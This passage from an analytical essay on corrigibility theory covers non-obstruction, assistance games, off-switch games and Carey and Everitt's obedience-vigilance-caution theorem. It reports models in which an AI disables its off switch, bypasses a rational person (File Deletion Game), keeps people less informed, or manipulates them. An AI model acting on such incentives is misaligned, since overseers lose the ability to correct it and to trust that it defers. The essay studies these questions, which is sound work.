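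if H ⊆ H′, then A(H′) ⊆ A(H)

Extending the guarantee to more people can lower the best payoff a given person can get from a permitted AI policy, but it can't raise it. Any loss falls on people who didn't need the wider protection.

The savings example shows how large the cost can be. To keep the arithmetic simple, hold the payoff with the AI off at 50 for everyone and the payoff with the simple tool at 60. If a person notices the hazard with probability q, their expected payoff with the powerful tool is

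100q − 1,000(1 − q) = 1,100q − 1,000

This is at least 50 only if q is at least 1,050/1,100, or about 95.5 percent. The table shows the effect of extending the guarantee to less attentive people.

| Least attentive person covered notices the hazard | That person's payoff with the powerful tool | Permitted tools | Best permitted payoff for someone who always notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 100 | Both | 100 |
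| 99% | 89 | Both | 100 |
| 96% | 56 | Both | 100 |
| 95% | 45 | Simple only | 60 |
| 90% | −10 | Simple only | 60 |

Someone who never misses the hazard loses 40 points when the guarantee is extended from people who notice it 96 percent of the time to people who notice it 95 percent. Extending it further, to 90 percent, takes away no more points. At 96 percent, the powerful tool satisfies non-obstruction even though the simple tool would serve the least attentive person better, because non-obstruction compares each tool only with having no AI.

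If H contained every conceivable human policy, including those of people who respond to any offer of help by doing something disastrous, almost no useful AI could pass. Every AI would pass if H were empty, because there would be nobody to obstruct, and a guarantee that covers only imaginary people protects real users hardly any better. A useful guarantee therefore needs some competence assumption, and the disagreement is about how much competence to assume.

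Carey and Everitt's theorem allows any change in goals and behavior, but only if the change preserves vigilance. This restriction matters because, for any AI that disobeys or fails to ensure vigilance, they can construct a change in goals and behavior under which the person suffers an arbitrarily large loss. They conclude that even a lapse in vigilance means there are worlds where the person is harmed by failing to control the AI. They also define their version of corrigibility relative to a particular human and interaction, so an AI may be corrigible with one user but not with another.

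Carey and Everitt note that a person with hardly any information can be vigilant by always asking for shutdown, and that better information about what the AI will do makes it easier to be vigilant with fewer requests. An ignorant person can thus stay safe by giving up the AI's benefits, but then the user makes the same tradeoff that the designer would otherwise make.

### A frame for analysis

Turner thought much of this criticism missed the purpose of non-obstruction, which he meant as a frame for analysis, not a rule for an AI to follow. He compared it to Kepler's laws, which describe how planets move but aren't a method for getting to the moon. On this view, it doesn't matter much that someone can invent an AI and a human policy that together satisfy non-obstruction and still lead to a bad result. He wanted to analyze real AI systems used by real people, who he thought were reasonably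 good at pursuing the goals that matter.

He added that corrigibility has the same weakness. People who pursue their goals badly won't get good outcomes even from an AI that accepts every correction. A short proof in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports him. In it, a fully corrigible AI proposes an action worth −2, when switching off is worth −1. The AI sends a truthful message and waits for an answer, but a careless overseer always tells it to go ahead and so always gets the worse result. The proof also covers the reverse case, in which an AI benefits the person without being corrigible, by immediately disabling its off switch and then doing something slightly useful.

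Turner's reply answers the knife-edge argument when that argument is read as a prediction about what an AI would do, because no AI would be searching for ways to pass the test. The same reason weakens the prediction of a locked-in 80s utopia. The reply also answers objections that rely on far-fetched human policies, because an analyst who studies real people can leave those policies out.

Collman, not fully satisfied, argued that non-obstruction must be a constraint of some kind, whatever its purpose, because it rules some behavior out. He also thought that assuming people always pursue their goals well means assuming away catastrophic error, and with it the alignment problem. Turner's definition of the human policy doesn't make that assumption, but an analyst using his framework can judge an AI correctly only if they have a realistic idea of what people would do.

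A mistaken analyst can do some of the same damage as a mistaken AI. Suppose a company builds several versions of the savings tool, tests them on its own engineers, who know where the hazard is, and releases the one with the best results. It will release the powerful tool, which works for informed people but harms the company's customers, even though no AI has computed anything about human policies.

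The reply also doesn't cover AI systems that use a model of people to choose their actions, such as the robot that Heitzig and Potham propose. A model that overestimates people leads such a robot directly to bad choices. Their robot doesn't always take the action with the highest score, partly because a wrong model can make an action seem to give people power when it doesn't. This makes the robot less likely to act on any single error, but it will still tend to favor actions the model overrates.

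Turner's claim that people are fairly competent is harder to assess, because the competence people need depends on how much harm a mistake does. In the savings example, the real person notices 90 percent of hazards, which many people would call fairly competent. If missing the hazard cost 100 instead of 1,000, noticing 75 percent would be enough for the powerful tool to pass. But the person would need to notice 95.5 percent at a cost of 1,000 and 99.5 percent at a cost of 10,000, so 90 percent is too low for either. Turner's examples of non-obstructive technology were calculators and the AI systems of 2020, and most mistakes with those did little harm.

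## What if people are wrong about their own goals?

Someone who knows everything an AI knows about the world can still be mistaken about what they want. To handle such mistakes, a commenter suggested that people tell the AI "our goals aren't on a spike", so that it would have no reason to protect narrow peaks such as the 80s utopia. The commenter thought this would obstruct nobody, because people whose goals really were on a spike wouldn't say it.

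Collman replied that telling the AI there are no spikes would be a statement about people's understanding and competence, not about their goals. In his account, spikes form when people narrow a wide set of goals, U, to a smaller set, T, and optimize for T even if their true goal lies elsewhere in U. Saying there are no spikes therefore amounts to promising that people never mistake a T for a U.

Suppose a group is planning a new town, and five goals fit everything its members have said they want. Three of the goals include only cheap housing and short commutes, and the other two also include quiet. Nobody in the group has lived beside a motorway, so they all conclude that quiet doesn't matter to them. An AI offers to build whichever plan they request, too quickly for them to change course halfway. The scores are invented.

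| | Each of the three goals in T | Each of the two goals that value quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway plan, AI off | 95 | 30 |
| Quieter plan, AI off | 90 | 85 |
| Motorway plan, built by the AI | 99 | 10 |
| Quieter plan, built by the AI | 94 | 90 |

With the AI off, the motorway plan is the better choice only if the chance that quiet matters is below about 8 percent. The group puts that chance at zero and chooses the motorway. An AI that assumes people never aim at the wrong goal predicts that anyone who values quiet will ask for the quieter plan, and that its help will raise their score from 85 to 90. It also predicts that scores for the goals in T will rise from 95 to 99, so it passes Turner's test. But people who value quiet without knowing it ask for the motorway, and the AI's help lowers their score from 30 to 10.

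The group's assurance about spikes wouldn't help the AI, because its members would sincerely give the same assurance whichever of the five goals they had.

Collman considered the no-spikes assumption stronger than his own proposal that people know what the AI knows, because people can choose the wrong target for reasons other than lacking that knowledge. For example, the AI might know how loud every bedroom will be but not whether the residents will mind. His comparison holds only for the full no-spikes assumption, which also requires people to hit whatever they aim at about equally well, because the correct-goal assumption alone still allows ignorance.

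### The goal as private knowledge

The correct-goal assumption is standard in assistance games, where a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a well-known version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in 2016. The game starts with a random draw of the goal, usually written θ, from a distribution that both players know. The robot watches what the person does, updates its estimate of θ and acts.

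In *AssistanceZero* (2025), the human policy takes the current state and the goal θ as inputs, while the robot has to work from the history of play. The environment has about 10^400 possible goals, so the robot starts out very uncertain about which one the human has, while the human knows it exactly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also gives θ only to the human. The human moves first and the robot sees that move before choosing its own, so the human's action also gives the robot a hint about θ.

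Some models allow for people to misreport their own preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* adds independent random noise to the preferences that a person reports. Because the noise averages zero, a robot can cut the typical error to a tenth by averaging 100 reports of the same preference. But averaging doesn't correct an omission that is repeated in every report, such as when a person who would value quiet never thinks to mention it.

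In *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong objected to the premise that people know their own goals. He thought people hold a collection of partial models of the world, with clear preferences inside each. What they say they want is a simplification of whichever model they have in mind, and it is reliable only in ordinary situations. In his view, their "true" reward doesn't exist until some later process constructs it by combining these partial preferences.

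In Armstrong's example, an AI asks a person what they really want. The person answers "money" and, when asked if they are sure, says yes. An AI that assumes people know their reward then maximizes money, with disastrous results. An AI that expects to find partial models would ask the person about cases where they have money without the things that usually accompany it, such as being rich when there is nothing to buy and everyone despises them. Armstrong conceded that this AI might still combine the answers badly, but it would at least investigate further.

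An assistance-game robot needn't take an answer literally, since it can allow for carelessness. Suppose it starts with even odds that money is the person's true goal and thinks each answer has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. One answer of "money" raises the probability to 90 percent, and a second raises it to almost 99 percent. The second increase is justified only if the answers are independent. If both come from the same simplified picture of life, the second adds nothing and the probability should stay at 90 percent. Armstrong's AI asks about unusual cases because they can prompt the person to use a different partial model.

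Armstrong accepted that the assumption is often harmless and leads to useful systems. But he expected disasters when designers push it to extremes, where a person's simplifications no longer fit the situation.

### What the 2026 theorems require of the human

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. The game lasts T rounds (T here is a number, not the set of goals above). In each round the person observes their current preference and acts, and the assistant sees the action and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1, which the assistant also sees.

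They measure success by *assistance regret*, the gap between what the pair earned and a fixed share of what the best pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned:

regret = (1 − 1/e) × (best pair's total reward) − (actual total reward)

The share 1 − 1/e is about 63 percent. The algorithms keep regret over T rounds from growing faster than about T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. Halving the bound on that average takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree beforehand on a code that turns sequences of human actions into instructions for the assistant, regret grows no faster than about √T, and halving the bound takes only four times as many rounds.

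Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share larger than 63 percent, unless randomized algorithms can quickly solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. The problem is difficult because the number of possible policy pairs grows exponentially with the size of the game.

Under the theorem, the assistant can use a fairly general learning method and needs to know only its own options and the rewards. The person has to do much more. They must observe their preference correctly in every round, run an algorithm that uses all their past preferences to plan for both players, and play their own half of the plan, which changes rarely so that the assistant can keep up. If they misread a preference, the algorithm plans for the wrong one, and the 63 percent guarantee applies at best to what they thought they wanted.

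Preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence has to be fixed before play begins. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an assistant whose help changes what the person wants, for instance by showing a town planner what motorway noise is like. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits when preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

The result also differs from non-obstruction, because it guarantees a share of what the best pair of policies would earn, not what the person would earn with the assistant off. If the best pair earns 0.9 per round, the guarantee approaches 0.57, so someone who could have earned 0.8 alone might do worse with the assistant and the theorem would still hold.

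### Learning by trying

People often find out what they like by trying things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) builds this into a model of assistance. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. In each round, the person suggests a machine, the robot pulls that one or another, and only the person sees the payout. The robot has to infer from the suggestions what the person is learning about their own preferences.

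Chan and colleagues proved that a robot can go wrong by assuming that a person already knows what they like. If the person does know and makes only random errors, the robot can choose whatever they have suggested most often. But suppose someone is choosing between a familiar radio station and a new one that they would come to prefer. The first song on the new station is dull, so they return to the familiar one. The robot takes this as evidence of a settled preference and keeps playing the familiar station. The person never hears the new station again and so never revises their opinion, and this can continue forever.

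A robot that accounts for the person's learning can avoid the trap. It keeps trying every option, at a rate that falls toward zero, and otherwise follows the person's most common suggestion. Chan and colleagues showed that the pair will eventually settle on the best option if the person suggests the option with the highest average reward so far more often than any other.

They also simulated 50 rounds with four machines that each paid either 0 or 1 per play. The table shows how much the robot's help raised or lowered total reward for five simulated ways of learning.

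| How the simulated person learns | Robot models the learning correctly | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks options in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favors options that might plausibly be best, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
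| Uses a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Assuming that people already knew their preferences made the robot worse than having no robot in four of the five cases. The robot that modeled learning correctly still slightly hurt the near-optimal learner, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training of the robot. A robot trained for the first kind of learner also helped the next three, so the model of learning doesn't always have to be exact.

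The learner who gained most from assistance was one who switched options after every loss. This is a poor strategy because it keeps abandoning good options, but each suggestion the learner makes shows the robot exactly what the last payout was. With help, this learner came close to the best unassisted strategy. How much a robot can help therefore depends partly on how much people's behavior reveals about their experience.

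These people were simulated, and mistakes in the model are easy to correct. If the robot chooses a bad option, it can try another in the next round, but nobody can keep rebuilding a real town to find out whether they like quiet.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied how much an AI can infer just by watching someone learn. They considered a learner whose average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks to zero. They proved that an observer can identify this learner's preferred action but, in general, nothing else about their preferences. Someone who always orders the same dish may love it and hate the others, or may like them all equally. If that dish is unavailable, an AI that knows only the favorite has little basis for choosing another.

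The observer can learn more if the person is Boltzmann-rational, because how often they choose each option then indicates its value. If their reliability β is 1 and they choose thrillers three times as often as comedies, the estimated difference in value is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound the error in such estimates, but they assume that the learner's view converges to the truth, which doesn't happen for someone who never notices a blind spot.

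In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) instead try to recover what the learner currently believes about the rewards, even if those beliefs are false. For a family of learning algorithms, they show how to use the probability of each choice to calculate how much better the learner believes one option is than another. The method works while the learner is still exploring. Once the learner has almost settled on one option, very different beliefs produce nearly the same behavior, so small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the estimated beliefs.

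Petriconi and colleagues argue that, without additional information, a learner's actions can reveal only these beliefs. The town planners would behave the same way whether they were right or wrong about quiet, so watching them more closely wouldn't help the AI. It would need other evidence, such as how people felt after moving beside a motorway.

### Preferences that form in conversation

Asking people what they want has a similar limit, because they may not know enough to answer. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that AI agents usually treat their users as experts who can answer any question about their preferences. But a first-time buyer of hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, and may be unable to say which depth they prefer until someone explains what it does.

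One approach sorts preferences by what a person needs in order to form them. People can state a preference about some features, such as price, as soon as they are asked. They can judge others only after seeing examples, and some require a technical explanation. In a simulated sweater-shopping study with 25 participants, every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. Examples led to a stated preference in 85 percent of the cases where participants asked for them, and explanations did so in 75 percent.

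Saracay and colleagues then tested five AI models with simulated shoppers who form preferences in this way. A model succeeded if the shopper picked the right item from its final list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3 percent when it received the full preferences at the start, but 27.6 percent when it had five turns of conversation to help the shopper work them out. No model exceeded 56 percent in any of the three product areas when preferences had to be worked out in conversation. Some shoppers failed to recognize the right item even when it was on the list, because the model hadn't taught them enough to tell it from the others.

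The test covers people who don't yet know what they want, but it still assumes that each shopper has one right item, fixed in advance, and that preferences never change once formed. *AcCoRD* (2026), another set of tests for AI agents, includes preferences that form only when the agent brings up relevant information. The agent can't learn these by asking directly, because the person doesn't have them yet.

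### What a guarantee can promise

Being unsure of a goal is the easiest case for a guarantee. An unsure person has several candidate goals and some idea of how likely each one is, so an AI can be guaranteed not to lower their expected score. Without the AI, a town planner who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that quiet matters would choose the quieter plan, for an expected score of 89. If the AI builds that plan, the expected score rises to 93.2. A guarantee about the expected score also allows the kind of compromise that Turner's strict rule forbids.

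The same promise doesn't protect people who are wrong about their goal. The planners who rule out quiet expect the AI to raise their score from 95 to 99, but for those who in fact value quiet, the score falls from 30 to 10. A useful guarantee has to cover goals that people have wrongly dismissed. The commenter who proposed the message about spikes also described a way to do this, which is to collect every goal that would have led people to act as they did and protect them all. In the town, this set is the whole of U, so the AI that builds the motorway plan fails to protect them all.

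An AI that persuades the planners to take quiet seriously would give them 94 or 90 with the quieter plan. It fails the strict test, because the score for the goals in T falls by a point, but it passes with the 98 percent margin. The hard part is deciding which goals belong in the set, since, as the commenter noted, the result depends sensitively on that choice. If the set leaves out quiet, the guarantee doesn't protect the people who need it. But including every conceivable goal would rule out almost every useful AI, just as covering every conceivable human policy would.

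People with no settled goal raise a different problem, because there is no true goal yet for a guarantee to refer to. Imagine a student who, if left alone, would take up painting and reach 70 by a painter's standards. An AI introduces them to chess, and they reach 90 by a chess player's standards but 20 by a painter's. The AI helped by the standard of the goal they ended up with, but did harm by the standard of the goal they would otherwise have formed. The student had neither goal at the start, so neither standard is obviously the right one. An AI that only had to satisfy the goals people end up with could also meet that requirement by steering them toward goals that are easy to satisfy.

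Turner's inequality still has some use here because it doesn't depend on knowing the person's actual goal. It can require that the student could do as well as before at whichever they turned out to want, painting or chess. It doesn't specify how far the AI may influence which of the two they come to want, so a guarantee would need a separate rule against manipulation.

*Vision* (2026) proposes designs for future assistants, including one that could recognize when a person has no single stable preference and stop asking for one. It also suggests that when several users want incompatible things, an assistant might point out the disagreement, follow a rule they agreed on earlier, or offer a compromise they can reverse.

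## Does an off switch protect someone who knows less than the AI?

An off switch seems to require less of people than other safeguards. They only have to stop the AI when they would rather it didn't continue, without describing a goal to it or understanding its plan. But the switch helps only if the AI leaves it working and the person presses it at the right times. Researchers have studied both conditions in small games, and in the earliest game the person knows everything that matters.

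### The original game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering one action and moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the person (for example, by disabling the switch), switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to the person whether or not the robot asked first, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value.

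Suppose the robot could book a trip, and it thinks the trip is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to its user.

| The robot's move | What happens | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Books the trip without asking | The trip goes ahead, good or bad | 2 |
| Switches itself off | No trip | 0 |
| Proposes the trip and waits | The user approves it only if it is good | 5 |

Waiting is best because the user approves the trip only if it is good and presses the switch only if it is bad, so the robot loses nothing by obeying. Even if the robot is 90 percent sure the trip is good, waiting is worth 9, while booking without asking is worth 8.4.

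In general, let G be the average benefit from the cases where the action is good, and L the average harm from the cases where it is bad, each weighted by its probability. Acting is worth G − L and waiting is worth G. Compared with the better of acting and switching off, waiting gains

min(G, L)

In the even-odds example, G is 5 and L is 3, so the robot gains 3 by waiting. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information, here the person's decision, never lowers the expected payoff of someone who uses it well.

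The result holds only if the person's decision is connected to U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of what the trip was worth, waiting would be worth only 1 and the robot would do better to book at once. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty made it defer more but accomplish less.

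The paper mentions that the robot might not know a key fact that the person knows, which is a reason to keep the switch. Its model leaves out the case where the robot knows a key fact that the person doesn't.

### Mistaken people and wrong priors

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered people who make mistakes. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

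σ² × (how strongly approval responds to U) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrides the robot's best guess)

A robot therefore defers more when it is less confident and when the person's choices track what is good for them rather than look random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

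In the trip example, suppose the user makes the right choice with probability q, whether the trip is good or bad. With even odds, waiting is worth 8q − 3, so the robot should wait if q is at least 62.5 percent. If the robot is 90 percent sure the trip is good, it should wait only if q is at least about 94 percent. A person therefore has to be more reliable to keep control of a more confident robot.

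In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a similar result for a robot that receives a series of orders and learns from them what the person wants. The best such robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. With anyone else, it can do better by sometimes disobeying, provided its model of the person is right. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

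A wrong prior, or starting belief about what people might want, can also remove the robot's reason to defer. If the robot has ruled out the possibility that the trip is bad, L is zero and it gains nothing by waiting. If there is any chance that the user will refuse by mistake, booking at once is then the better choice. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives scenarios in which programmers' errors in the robot's reward function have this effect. CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the assistance game on which the off-switch game builds. Carey argues for systems whose obedience depends on less than the entire prior being right, such as on one small module that engineers have verified.

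*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) tests the result by changing other assumptions. In one version, the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. If the person rejects the first and tells the robot to shut off, the robot does better to idle for a round and then propose the second. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut off" restores obedience, because an order to shut off then means that no other proposal is worth hearing. The paper also considers a robot that takes the user's time into account. Such a robot will sometimes act without asking, because a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be too annoying to use.

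Freedman and Gleave point out that the robot will defer to a person it believes is rational, whether or not they are. But a person who is less rational than the robot believes may approve a plan with subtly harmful consequences, and the robot will then misjudge what they want.

This can make a fully obedient robot harmful. Suppose a trip has a 90 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 10 percent chance of being worth −1,000, and the user chooses correctly 90 percent of the time. A robot that thinks its user never makes mistakes expects 9 from waiting. The true expected payoff is

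0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = −1.9

which is worse than no robot at all. With a correct model of the user, the robot would have switched itself off. A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post argued that human irrationality matters less than whether the robot's model of it is right. The example supports this, although a correct model protects the user here by taking the decision away from them.

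### When the AI has private information

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows. In their game, the person and the AI each observe part of the situation and then play as before. The two players still share one payoff function, asking the person still doesn't reduce the payoff, and the person is still rational. To measure how well the players could do, Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff, as if the person and the AI had agreed on a plan beforehand.

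Their main example is the File Deletion Game. Someone asks an assistant to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system with equal probability, and only they know which. The assistant gets a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which. The table gives the payoff from running the code. Not running it has a payoff of 0.

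| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, its waiting doesn't tell the person anything about the code. On version 1.0 they face an even chance of +3 or −5, an average of −1, so they refuse. On version 2.0 the average is +2, so they approve. The code runs only in the bottom row, and the expected payoff over the four equally likely cases is

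(0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. Legacy code now runs on both versions and modern code runs only where it works, so the expected payoff is

(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4

Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal plan. Under it, the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time, which would never be an advantage in the original game. If the assistant asked about legacy code, a person with version 1.0 would refuse for fear that the code was modern, and useful code would go unused.

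The person's average payoff is 2 under both plans on version 2.0 and rises from 0 to 1.5 on version 1.0, so they lose nothing on either version. The calculation shows what an AI that maximizes the payoff has an incentive to do. Garber and colleagues don't conclude that AI systems should bypass people whenever that raises the payoff, because a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about.

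Now suppose the assistant makes the informed-human assumption and credits the person with its own observation. It expects the person to know both the version and the type of code, and therefore to approve exactly the two combinations that work. It predicts that waiting will be worth

(3 + 0 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 2

No plan could beat this, so the assistant always waits. The real person can't see the type of code, and the actual payoff is 1.

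| Assistant | Legacy code | Modern code | Predicted payoff | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows what the person can see | Runs it | Waits | 7/4 | 7/4 |
| Thinks the person sees the type of code | Waits | Waits | 2 | 1 |

An AI that is too optimistic about the person therefore defers too much here. Its optimism raises the predicted value of waiting and leaves the predicted value of acting without the person unchanged, so in a single round with free feedback it can only make the AI more willing to wait. Someone who checked only whether an AI left its off switch alone would prefer the one that is too optimistic.

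The person loses three quarters of a point because of the mistake, but they are no worse off than with no assistant. In File Deletion, an ignorant person is protected because they judge correctly how much they don't know. They know they can't see the type of code, and they refuse when the average is bad. The user in the trip example had no such protection, because they approved one disastrous trip in ten.

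### More information, less deference

An AI's deference would do no harm if the person really were as well informed as the AI. Garber and colleagues call the AI's observations redundant if they reveal nothing about the situation beyond what the person's own observations reveal. They prove that some best plan then has the AI always wait, because the person could make any choice the AI could make, at least as well. This holds even if neither of them knows the full situation. In the original game, the AI's observations are redundant because the person already knows U.

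Conversely, if the person's observations are redundant, the AI never waits in at least one best plan. In File Deletion, an assistant that could also see the version number would run the code only when it would work, and would earn 2 without asking anyone.

Garber and colleagues show that, between these extremes, an AI can defer less as the person learns more. In a variant of File Deletion, the person has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 with equal probability, and the code is of type A or type B.

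| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the person can see only the first digit of the version number. They refuse if it is 1, because running either type of code then loses on average, and approve if it is 2. The best plan is for the assistant always to wait, which is worth 1.

If the person can see the whole version number, they can refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 1.1. The best plan is now for the assistant to run type A without asking and wait only with type B, so it waits half the time instead of always. The code then runs in every case except the one with a payoff of -5, for an expected payoff of 4/3.

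The new information makes waiting more useful. If the assistant kept waiting with both types, the payoff would rise from 1 to 7/6. But the information also allows an even better plan, in which the assistant sometimes acts alone. Garber and colleagues explain that, in general, new information lets the pair run the code in combinations of cases they couldn't single out before, and the best of these combinations may require more waiting or less.

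Making the AI less informed can also reduce deference. In another example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in someone's code. If there are few, some or many bugs, a novice gains 2, 3 or 4 points from the fix, while an expert loses 4, loses 1 or gains 2. The person knows their own skill but not the number of bugs. An assistant that can tell all three levels apart lets the person decide unless there are many bugs, so that experts can refuse a fix that would hurt them. The expected payoff is 11/6.

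If the assistant can't tell "some" from "many", it waits for permission only when there are few bugs, and the payoff falls to 5/3. If it also waited in the other two cases, experts would avoid a loss of 1 but miss a gain of 2, because they can't tell those cases apart either. The weaker assistant therefore waits for permission a third of the time instead of two thirds.

In some of these plans, the person can learn from the fact that the AI waited. In the original File Deletion Game, for example, a question from the assistant means that the code is modern. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the whole problem as a game in which one player's move can inform the other. People may not draw such inferences, and Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which players who can't coordinate beforehand tend to reason only one or two steps ahead. They therefore also studied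 a person who ignores what the AI's waiting reveals. The AI can still defer less when this person knows more or when the AI knows less. Giving this person more information can even lower the payoff, so an AI that maximizes the payoff could have a reason to keep them less informed.

Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples, but they show that designers can't assume that informing people or restricting what the AI can see will always make the AI defer more.

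### Obedience, vigilance and caution

The File Deletion Game suggests that an off switch protects an ignorant person only if the switch works, the person uses it when the average outcome looks bad, and being switched off is acceptable. Carey and Everitt turn these conditions into definitions. In their model, the AI acts, the person decides whether to request shutdown, the AI responds, and the system either shuts down or continues. U is the person's actual utility, U(off) is what it would be if the AI shut down, and I is the information the person has when they decide.

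- **Obedience:** if the person requests shutdown, for whatever reason, the AI shuts down with probability 1.
- **Vigilance:** whenever E[U | I] < E[U(off) | I], the person requests shutdown. E[ | I] is the average given the person's information.
- **Caution:** E[U(off)] ≥ 0, where 0 is a neutral level of utility.

Carey and Everitt call an AI beneficial if E[U] ≥ 0. They prove that an AI is beneficial if it is obedient, cautious and ensures that the person is vigilant. The proof sorts situations by what the person knows. Where continuing would be worse on average than stopping, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient AI complies, so the result equals U(off). In every other situation, the actual result is at least as good as U(off) on average. Averaging over all situations gives

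E[U] ≥ E[U(off)] ≥ 0

where the last step is caution, the condition that excludes an AI that has made itself indispensable.

In File Deletion, the assistant that always waits meets all three conditions, and its payoff of 1 is above 0. The assistant that runs legacy code at once earns more but is not obedient, because a request to stop would have no effect.

The disobedient assistant loses the protection of Carey and Everitt's Theorem 14, which links obedience and vigilance to non-obstruction under changes that preserve vigilance. Suppose the person comes to care about something that legacy code would destroy, so that running it has a payoff of −100 on either version. The assistant that always waits will still do no harm, because the person will refuse whenever the average payoff is negative. The disobedient assistant follows its fixed policy and runs legacy code half the time, so the expected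 payoff is about −49 even if modern code still earns 5 on version 2.0.

By the proof above, obedience and vigilance are enough for non-obstruction. Obedience doesn't depend on what the person wants, and the changes preserve vigilance by definition, so the comparison with shutdown still holds after the change. Caution isn't needed, because non-obstruction compares the AI only with shutting it down. Carey and Everitt show that obedience and vigilance are also necessary, using the constructed losses mentioned earlier, which occur in exactly the cases where the AI disobeys or vigilance lapses.

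Because those losses have no limit, the person must be vigilant with probability 1. If someone fails to request shutdown once in a million times, a loss of ten million then lowers their expected utility by 10. A cap on losses could weaken this requirement. If lapses have probability p and lose the person at most K on average compared with shutdown, an obedient AI leaves their expected utility at most p × K below what shutdown would give. With a lapse rate of 1 percent and a cap of 50, that is at most half a point. Carey and Everitt's theorem has no cap, and they expect some existing methods for keeping people vigilant to fall short of its standard.

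A person can be vigilant without knowing everything the AI knows, because vigilance depends on the information the person has. In File Deletion, someone on version 2.0 who approves legacy code loses a point, but they are still vigilant because approving was worth 2 on average. However, these averages use the real probabilities and the AI's actual policy, not the person's beliefs about them, so someone who is confident but wrong about either can fail to be vigilant while doing what they think is best.

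Suppose legacy code on version 2.0 has a payoff of −6 instead of −1. Approving is then worth −0.5 on average, so a vigilant person refuses. Someone who wrongly thinks that 95 percent of the code is modern expects to gain 4.45, so they approve. They have the same information as the vigilant person and a working off switch, but they would be better off without the assistant. The guarantee holds for a person who knows less than the AI only if they judge the risk accurately, or at least refuse whenever it might be too high.

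Carey and Everitt's definition of vigilance also uses the person's true utility function, so people who misjudge their own goals can fail to be vigilant even with perfect knowledge of the facts. The town planners who value quiet without realizing it would let the AI build the motorway, when by this definition they should have stopped it. Vigilance assumes less about people's knowledge of the facts than the informed-human assumption does, but it still requires them to decide whether to stop the AI according to their true goals.

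Vigilance is hard for an AI to ensure. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximizes any chosen reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution, but checking the last two directly requires the person's true utility function. They acknowledge that designers who had that function could build an AI to maximize it, and would need the person's instructions much less. An AI could also satisfy the conditions while manipulating people, for example into being vigilant, as long as it did enough good to make up for the harm.

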